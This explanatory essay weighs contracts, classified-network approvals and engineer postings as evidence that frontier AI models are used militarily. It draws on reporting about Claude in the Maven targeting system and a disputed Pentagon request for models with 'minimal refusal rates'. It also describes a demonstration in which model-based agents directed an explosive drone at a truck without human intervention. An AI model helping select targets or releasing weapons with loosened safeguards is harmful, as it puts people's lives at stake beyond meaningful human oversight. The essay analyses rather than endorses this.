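# Defense ties and state control of frontier AI developers as signs of military use

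## What counts as military use, and what makes a sign informative

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. In the United States they include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), and in China they include DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both governments have built closer ties with these companies through contracts, security approvals and requests for secrecy, and some people now propose public ownership. Some of these ties are good evidence that the most capable AI is being used in war, but others would appear even if soldiers used the models only to write memos. News coverage tends to present both kinds as signs of use in war. To tell them apart, an observer needs a definition of military use and a way to measure how much a piece of news should change an estimate of that use.

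The American customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is in charge of AI. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, who had overseen the office directly, placed it under the research and engineering chief. An outsider would have learned very little from this change in the organization chart alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records two opposite readings of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the office's predecessor, took the move as a message that AI was not a priority, while supporters took it as the next step in an AI-first push.

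The Department of Defense (2025) told Congress that China continues to accelerate its development of military AI. Chinese developers work under a policy of military-civil fusion, in which civilian and military bodies share technology, people and facilities. A Chinese developer's link to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, therefore arises under different conditions from an American developer's defense contract.

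Google and OpenAI once placed limits on military use of their AI that they have since loosened. In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. In June 2018 it told staff that it would let the contract lapse, after more than 4,000 employees had signed a protest letter and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. OpenAI banned all "military and warfare" use until 10 January 2024, when it deleted that phrase but kept a narrower rule against using its services to develop or use weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT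 for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Google dropped its own pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI* post cited global competition and the company's belief that democracies should lead in AI, and did not mention the old pledge. By spring 2026 Google had agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About a thousand employees signed a letter against military use of the technology, one researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, but management did not change course.

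### Four levels of use

"Military use" covers both a clerk asking a chatbot to shorten an email and a program releasing a missile. These cases can be sorted into four levels by how close they come to the use of force.

**Office use** is drafting, searching and summarizing, the work any large employer buys a chatbot for. One example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for such tools. CDAO counts one million unique users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval covers unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

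**Operational support** means helping staff understand a situation or plan an operation, for instance by summarizing intelligence, without choosing what to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays press reports indicating that planners had used Claude, which appeared after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. CENTCOM is Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

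**Targeting use** begins when a model helps to find, locate or rank things to attack. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Claude was used in the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform Palantir developed from Project Maven. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. CDAO has also started a project with US Indo-Pacific Command that is meant to field "initial targeting agents" within its first year.

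**Weapon control** means that a model steers or releases a weapon. The clearest public example comes from Scout AI, a company that is not a frontier developer. In its test, software agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots) sent an off-road vehicle to a waypoint, launched drones from the vehicle and directed them at an unarmed truck. According to TechSpot, one drone set off its explosive charge on impact, and no human intervened. The demonstration shows that weapon control by such models is possible in practice, but it is not evidence that any army uses them this way.

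Some cases are borderline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) reported that an OpenAI model would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for drones, but would have no part in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or exercising targeting authority. By that description the model does not control weapons, but it comes close, because a mistranslated order could send a drone to the wrong place. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. That limits where a model can run more than what it can command, since Scout AI's agents gave orders to separate flight-control software in the machines.

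The levels also help explain a dispute from the Maven protests. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The protesters replied, in a letter reprinted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct applications. Greene was denying weapon control, while the employees were worried about targeting use. They had reason to worry, because software that labels the cars, buildings and people in drone footage can help an operator pick a target. Both sides could be right, since denying use at one level does not rule out use at the levels below it.

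The level of military use depends on the task the model performs, whatever the platform around it is for. Maven contains a language-model tool for looking up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That task is office work, even though Maven is a targeting system.

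### Access, use and effect

A tie between a developer and a military may be evidence of access (the military can run the model), use (people run it for some task), or effect (operations turn out differently because of it). Effect requires use, and use requires access. But a military can have access to a model without using it, as when a ministry holds a license that nobody uses, and it can use a model without changing how operations turn out.

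Claude is the best-documented case. Access dates from November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring the model to classified networks. Press reports from the Iran war are evidence of use, but the Pentagon's later migration away from Claude may be stronger evidence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, which implies that Claude had been doing some of that work. The migration does not show the level of use, however, because the workloads could have been target lists or travel forms.

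A model's effect is much harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in which an Army corps with Maven and roughly 20 people matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But the exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, and Claude joined Maven only in late 2024, so Claude can hardly explain the gain. For language models specifically, CSIS reports a fivefold increase in targeting speed, but that figure comes from one anonymous official whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for a book on Maven.

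People who have studied the system disagree about how much Claude contributes. Defense One treats it as an add-on. The parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any language model, and Defense One describes Claude as coordinating the other components and simplifying the operator's work, without recommending targets directly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the combination of Claude and Maven more credit, saying that commanders can ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, have them ranked by importance, and get new lists minutes after a strike. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a model that helps assemble a ranked list for an officer has taken part in targeting, even if another program detected the radar. Defense One's argument mainly concerns how much difference Claude makes, since an interface that saves an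 officer ten minutes may change a campaign a great deal or hardly at all.

Even when a military is known to have access to a company's AI model, the head of that company may not know whether the model was used in a particular strike. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that intelligence maps still didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when a reporter asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike, he did not know, although the military's access to them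 was beyond doubt by then.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

The standard measure of a sign's value as evidence is the likelihood ratio. For a sign that a military is using a particular developer's models for targeting, this is the probability of seeing the sign if the military is using them that way, divided by the probability of seeing it if the military is not. A ratio of 1 means the sign is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence about targeting use.

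The ratio acts on odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the basic rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the estimate before seeing the sign, and the posterior is the estimate after seeing it. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

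An analyst might start with a 20% prior probability of targeting use. The developer then signs a general contract with the defense ministry. Such a contract would appear in 95% of cases with targeting use, but also in 70% of cases without it, since ministries buy a lot of office software. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.34 and the probability rises from 20% to 25%.

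Of 100 possible worlds, 20 have targeting use and 80 do not. The contract appears in 19 of the 20 worlds with targeting use and in 56 of the other 80. So someone who sees a contract is in one of 75 worlds, and only 19 of those, about a quarter, have targeting use.

Suppose instead that the developer's engineers work alongside a command's targeting staff, and that this happens in 80% of worlds with targeting use and 10% of worlds without. The ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2 and the estimate rises to 67%, or 16 of the 24 worlds where engineers work alongside that staff.

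The contract is present in 95% of cases of targeting use and the desks in 80%, yet the contract is far weaker evidence. Nearly all the difference in strength comes from how often each sign appears when there is no targeting use. A sign that appears in 70% of cases without targeting use can't have a likelihood ratio above 1/0.70, or 1.43, even if targeting use is impossible without it. People who argue that a contract or a policy change "had to come first" are usually right, but the limit still applies to those signs.

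OpenAI's deletion of its military ban gave good reason for alarm but was almost uninformative about targeting. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that a clear prohibition had given way to flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left room to support military operations as long as OpenAI avoided weapons development in a narrow sense. But OpenAI would have had to delete the same words even if it had wanted only routine administrative work from the Pentagon, because a ban on all "military and warfare" use covers payroll as well as bombing. Its stated reason was similarly modest. It wanted to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Intercept also found hints that military personnel were already using ChatGPT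 for paperwork.

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks in February 2026, but that does not make the deletion a stronger sign in retrospect. In 2024, the deletion was about as consistent with a future in which OpenAI supplied only payroll software as with one in which it made that agreement. It was strong evidence for the weaker claim that OpenAI meant to sell to the Pentagon at all. A likelihood ratio always belongs to a particular hypothesis, so the hypothesis has to specify the developer and the level of use before anyone can judge how informative a sign is.

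### When no sign appears

The absence of a sign is also evidence, and the same arithmetic applies. The ratio is now the probability of *not* seeing the sign under targeting use divided by the probability of not seeing it otherwise. If the public always heard about engineers joining a targeting staff, hearing nothing would give a ratio of 0.20/0.90 and lower the 20% estimate to about 5%.

If secrecy hides three out of four such placements, regardless of what the engineers do there, the public will hear of a placement in 20% of worlds with targeting use and 2.5% of worlds without it.

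| Sign (illustrative numbers, prior 20%) | Seen with targeting use | Seen without it | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, always public | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Engineers placed, always public | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Engineers placed, one case in four public | 20% | 2.5% | 67% | 17% |

If secrecy hides the same share of placements whether or not targeting is under way, a sighting is as strong evidence as before. The absence of a sighting becomes much weaker evidence, lowering the estimate only from 20% to 17%. In practice officials probably guard targeting work more closely than office work, which weakens sightings as evidence too. If one in ten placements became public where targeting was under way, and one in four elsewhere, the likelihood ratio for a sighting would fall from 8 to 3.2.

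The lack of a known contract is weaker evidence against targeting use than the table's top row might suggest, because some contracts are not public and a developer's model can also reach the military through another company. Palantir, for example, announced that it was taking Claude onto classified networks eight months before CDAO's award to Anthropic.

The signs that become public often do so late. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, but the news came out on 28 April, in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic had also submitted a proposal to the contest, which the public knows because unnamed people told reporters for Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Intercept had to sue for the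 paperwork behind the 2025 awards, and it received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Even within Google, many staff did not know the company had signed for classified work, according to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

Project Maven is the oldest and clearest case. Google signed a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon in September 2017, and the contract became public only in March 2018, as The Intercept (2019) recounts. Google then told employees that it was "only" a $9 million project, until leaks revealed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. In February 2018, five months into the contract, Google still had a reputation for avoiding most military work, and an observer would have found no public sign to the contrary.

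## Contracts: prototypes, spending ceilings and production orders

The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to each of four frontier developers when they signed contracts in 2025, although headlines put each contract at $200 million. The headlines made these contracts seem larger than they were, whereas Google had made its Maven contract sound small. The gap between the two figures comes from the type of contract, which also determines how a small trial can turn into a large purchase.

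### From prototype to production

All four companies signed other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules and let the two sides write their own terms. The Pentagon uses these agreements mainly for prototypes, under section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The section covers a broad range of prototypes, including a proof of concept, a business process, a demonstration of usefulness in operations, and a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes. An existing chatbot can therefore count as a prototype if the Pentagon is testing it on a new task.

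The process starts with a competition, which the law requires as far as practicable. The project must also meet one of four conditions. The simplest is that a company from outside the traditional defense industry plays a significant part. If officials expect a cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must certify in writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must certify that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress gets 30 days' notice. A $200 million agreement is well below that threshold.

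The company then delivers the agreed work. The 2025 awards are fixed-amount agreements, in which the government pays set sums as the company reaches milestones instead of reimbursing its costs. The two sides can modify the agreement during the work to add tasks, time or money.

If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and decides that the prototype succeeded, it can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. The law defines production as work to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued or expanded use, so a subscription for a whole command would qualify. Since the law changed in December 2022, officials can award production contracts this way even if their original request for proposals did not mention the possibility, and the Department of Defense (2023) amended its procurement rules to match. For a production award above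 $100 million, a senior official must certify the national security need and notify the defense committees of Congress.

OpenAI's project was structured so that it could lead to a production agreement, Harper reported for DefenseScoop. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon plans to buy on a large scale, because the law opens the same route to any company that wins a prototype competition and completes the work. The use of an other transaction agreement is also weak evidence. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such agreements the default for the Pentagon's main software development programs, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress.

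A production award would be more informative, but outsiders can easily miss one. In fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through these agreements and about $2 billion to production. These totals don't measure how many prototypes succeeded, because many go into production under ordinary contracts, which the Pentagon does not systematically trace back to the prototype. Of 18 weapon programs GAO examined, ten planned to switch to an ordinary contract for production.

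### What the Pentagon committed in 2025

OpenAI received its award first, in June 2025. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) calls it similar to the awards that followed in July. The four awards CDAO announced on 14 July included OpenAI's. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists only the other three, which went to Anthropic, Google, and a company called AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be the entity xAI used. The agreement numbers are consecutive, ending in 0012 for OpenAI and 0013 to 0015 for the others. The combined ceiling was therefore $800 million, not the $1 billion that results from counting OpenAI's award twice.

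A ceiling is the most the government may pay under a contract, and an obligation is money it has legally committed. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, according to the Department of War, and the same amount to each of the other three companies. The four obligations total just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling.

The share of a contract that the Pentagon obligates at signing varies enormously, as other contracts from the same day's list show.

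| Contract | Ceiling or total value | Obligated at signing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the July awards to AI developers | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1% |
| Base maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base (Alutiiq) | $464.1 million | $15,000 | 0.003% |
| Upkeep of a relay control system (Lockheed Martin) | $58.5 million | $5.8 million | 10% |
| Building renovations (Imperial Construction) | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | 100% |

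The Air Force pays for base upkeep order by order, so Alutiiq's initial $15,000 doesn't show how much the Air Force will eventually spend. For the AI awards too, the amounts the Pentagon obligated after signing are better evidence than the initial sums.

In OpenAI's case that was one dollar. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry on a commercial site that compiles federal procurement records, shows an end date moved by a year to June 2027 and a total of $1,999,999 obligated as of 31 March 2026. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows Anthropic's total still at $1,999,998 in August 2025, but that was only a month after the award. About $2 million may be what CDAO usually pays to start a prototype. HigherGov's *HQ0883269E003* shows that in January 2026 it obligated the same amount to C3.ai, a business software company that does not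 train frontier models.

These sums were tiny compared with the developers' revenue. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* reported that OpenAI was taking in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year in June 2025. At that rate, $2 million was less than two hours of revenue, and the full $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, would have added about 1%. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026.

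The amounts were even smaller relative to the Pentagon's budget. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026) puts the department's request for fiscal year 2027 at $1,450 billion. At that rate, it would spend the $8 million in about three minutes and the full $800 million in under five hours.

### What the released documents contain

The companies are very unlikely to have signed for the first payment, and the contract documents give a better idea of what each side wanted. The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and published its findings in September 2026. The released pages include the original agreements with all four developers and some later amendments.

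OpenAI publicly described its award as a pilot to improve administrative operations, with examples such as health care for military families, acquisition data and cyber defense. The contracts are much broader. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". According to The Intercept's summary, the intended applications range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". OpenAI had chosen the mildest examples, though the official notices had also publicly mentioned warfighting.

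Much of what the Pentagon bought was advice. Each company promised briefings on how its models perform, forecasts of where frontier AI is heading, and feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible deployment. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

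The Pentagon could also give the developers test data for military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on operational missions and threats. The contracts describe the purpose as refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". This information matters more than the money, because a developer that knows which military tasks its model fails at can train the next model to do them better. Sharing it is still preparation for use, and the military may not go on to use the models.

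The companies also agreed to predict the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's rule change in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls this a conflict of interest. She argues that the developers' forecasts so far have rested on little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She thinks independent assessors should make the predictions instead.

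Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore tell that more work followed the first phase, but not whether it was a targeting tool or more seminars.

The most concrete change came in an amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers will help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents the engineers as a safeguard and says security-cleared safety researchers will also be involved.

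Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The documents do provide for close cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that it involves such systems. The clause on engineers permits postings but doesn't record any, and a combatant command also has thousands of people doing logistics and paperwork. A confirmed posting to a targeting staff would be much stronger evidence. The clause does show that by February 2026 the Pentagon and OpenAI were planning for people at the commands to work with the model.

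The government also blacked out this amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, which is weak evidence of looser control at those companies because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial chatbots decline some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. One document from the lawsuit, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, covers testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI signed that version, it agreed to supply the military with such models.

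OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that it did. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The document's history, as reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives some reason for doubt. The request was only for final contracts, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days later said that the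 document was not final and that the correct one would follow at some point. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the signed version, which would settle the matter. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, which Khlaaf thinks probably means one with few or no safeguards. The Intercept argues, plausibly, that a model would need much looser limits before it could help with spying, targeting or killing. But the Pentagon had a reason to ask for the change even if it planned no targeting use, because analysts who summarize reports on bomb-making or translate extremist propaganda would run into the same refusals. The request is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model for some kind of intelligence or combat work,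 since routine memos rarely trigger refusals.

### Whether any award has reached production

As of early December 2026, no production award to any of the four developers appears to be public. OpenAI's agreement was still listed as a prototype in March 2026. Anthropic lost its chance of a production award, at least for now, when it refused the Pentagon's terms for classified networks and the Pentagon moved to exclude it.

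The lack of a production award is weaker evidence than usual that the military was still experimenting, because OpenAI moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its prototype agreement, and the legal meaning of "prototype" is wide enough to allow that. By September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters that people working on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, as Vincent reported. The military was therefore using both models on a targeting platform while the public record showed no production award to either developer.

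Public records are also incomplete. USAspending, the government's main public spending site, doesn't have to list other transaction agreements, and since early 2026 the other federal database has required a login, according to Poulson. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the Pentagon deleted entries for about $200 million of AI surveillance contracts, including $142 million for Maven work by the staffing company ECS Federal. A defense official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules to justify the deletion.

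### Buying learning and buying use

A contract's content is therefore a better guide than its label to whether the military is paying to learn about a tool or to use it. The contract is for learning if it mainly provides knowledge, such as through test results, briefings and exercises, and for use if it pays for people to keep working with the tool. Trials need little beyond research money, but regular use creates costs that trials usually don't.

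The 2025 awards drew on research and development funds, while Lockheed Martin's upkeep contract in the table drew on operations and maintenance funds, which pay for running what the military already has. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes continued support for GenAI.mil, according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. That is good evidence of lasting use, though mostly in offices. The request also includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. This much larger sum is less informative. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* points out that the line had no money in earlier years, and that the budget document neither breaks it down nor names the agency that would spend it.

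In July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 existing contracts into a single agreement with Palantir (U.S. Army, 2025). Having that many contracts to merge shows that the Army had moved beyond experimenting. No comparable set of contracts is public for a frontier developer. Even a production award can shrink, as Microsoft's did. The Army gave the company a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but after technical problems and delays it cut back the program and planned a new competition, according to GAO.

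**Named users.** The 2025 award notices do not name any unit that would use the prototypes. In the July announcement, CDAO said separately that combatant commands and the Joint Staff would get models through an Army workspace run on software from the company Ask Sage, and that others would get them through existing platforms, including Maven. From the start, the Pentagon was buying advice and prototypes from the developers while its staff got access to the models by other routes.

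In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". According to HigherGov, the command obligated the agreement's full value of $3.5 million, 75% more than CDAO had obligated to OpenAI. The agreement attracted almost no attention until Poulson wrote about it in March 2026. It too is officially a prototype agreement, but the training suggests that Cyber Command intends its staff to use the product. Cyber Command attacked Iranian communications at the start of the 2026 war, but the contract is not evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, since staff could also use them for office work such as writing reports.

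By these criteria, the original 2025 awards paid for learning rather than use. OpenAI's agreement moved toward use with the February 2026 amendment, which provided for engineers to help staff use the model. The publicly visible price of everything added to the agreement since signing was one dollar. None of the four criteria distinguishes office use from targeting, because an email assistant for the whole Army would also need a budget line, repeat orders, users and training. An observer can tell them apart only by knowing which unit is using the model and for what task.

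### Cheap licenses and heavy use

Contract value can be a poor measure of military use because AI software can be almost free. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Under those terms, a whole department could use the model every day and the contract value would hardly change. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI announced its Pentagon award together with an offer to sell its products to every federal agency, so officials had another way to get Grok.

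Use of the GenAI.mil portal grew quickly, from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), more than half of the roughly 3 million people it is meant for. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which seems too high, since CDAO's count of prompts when the portal had one million users came to only about 40 per person in total.

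A small contract can't rule out heavy use, because licenses can be cheap. Large contracts are still informative, since a customer has little reason to keep paying for support, training and repeat orders if nobody uses the product. Contract spending is therefore much stronger evidence of use than a lack of spending is evidence against it. Heavy use at low cost is also more plausible for office work than for targeting, because a model that works with classified intelligence needs paid secure hosting and engineers to connect it to other systems. But that money may go to a cloud provider or a company such as Palantir instead of the developer, so a search under "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" would miss it.

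Payments may become a better sign of how much the government uses AI models. In September 2026 GSA announced a discount with OpenAI that replaces the flat fee with charges based on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Agreements with other developers, including Anthropic, were due to expire at the end of that month. Under a flat fee, the government pays the same however much it uses the model. If the Pentagon buys by the token, a jump in its payments to a developer will be a sign of heavier use. The payments still won't show what the model is used for, because a leave request will cost the same as an intelligence summary of equal length.

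## Approval to run on classified networks

Staff have to handle secret intelligence on a separate network, so the network a model runs on narrows down its possible tasks. Payments don't do this as well, because an intelligence summary and a leave request may use the same number of tokens. A model needs several approvals to run on a classified network, and these mostly concern data security rather than the quality of the model's work.

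### From the commercial cloud to a Secret network

Frontier models need large data centers, so approval starts with the cloud service that hosts them. The General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks cloud services for the whole government against a standard list of security controls. Its top grade is High. The Pentagon adds its own grades, called impact levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency oversees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

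| Impact level | Data covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information | A recruiting website |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Health and personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, unclassified national security systems | Maintenance data for a weapon |
| 6 | Information up to Secret | Many operational plans |
| "7" | Top Secret information | The most sensitive intelligence |

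Levels 1 and 3 are no longer part of the scale. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term level 7 "semi-official", and Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) describes the environments at levels 6 and 7 as secret and top-secret.

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because classified data travel on networks with no connection to the public internet. The military's main Secret network is SIPRNet, and its main Top Secret network is JWICS. Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies have built separate data centers for customers with classified data.

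The final step is an authorization to operate, the formal decision that a system may run on a given network. The authorizing official, a senior official in the organization responsible for the system, reads the security assessment and accepts the remaining risk. The assessors look at who can log in, how the system encrypts and records data, how fast its operators fix known flaws, and what else connects to it. Other organizations can accept the same evidence instead of repeating the tests, so a company that builds on an approved system needs much less new evidence.

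Approval to run on a classified network doesn't establish that a model is fit for a particular mission. An assessor can confirm that a prompt about an Iranian radar site stays on the Secret network without checking whether the model can recognize a radar site. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), but that doesn't show which tests the Pentagon ran. The rules are stricter for weapons. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, according to the blogger thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026).

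### Who can see and change the model

Engineers install a model on a classified network by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, onto servers inside the network. Prompts and answers then stay on that network, and the developer can't update the model over the internet as it would a consumer chatbot. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy told a court the company can supply an update only if the government and the cloud provider approve it. Ramasamy also wrote that Anthropic staff cannot log in to change or disable the model during an operation.

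The government argued that Anthropic might have secret access to deployed models but later backed away from that argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treated the lack of access as undisputed. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block requests. In March, thezvi described much closer supervision, with filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The court's description deserves more weight because it rests on sworn statements that the government did not contest.

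Developers are therefore unreliable sources on how the military uses their models on classified networks. Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, as one would expect under this arrangement. A developer's assurance that nobody uses its model for targeting would be weak evidence for the same reason, unless the developer had learned more from its partners or from engineers working with the customer.

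### Claude Gov and the companies that followed

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first frontier model on highly restricted classified networks, which it reached through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. But Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, although the agencies still had to accredit the service. Claude was at least the first frontier model that the Pentagon is publicly known to have relied on.

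American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partners' platforms in March 2025. According to thezvi, Anthropic's own $200 million agreement, signed that July, also covered classified networks, but The Intercept describes classified deployment as the subject of a follow-up deal that Anthropic refused to sign.

A separate government version of Claude had practical advantages. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

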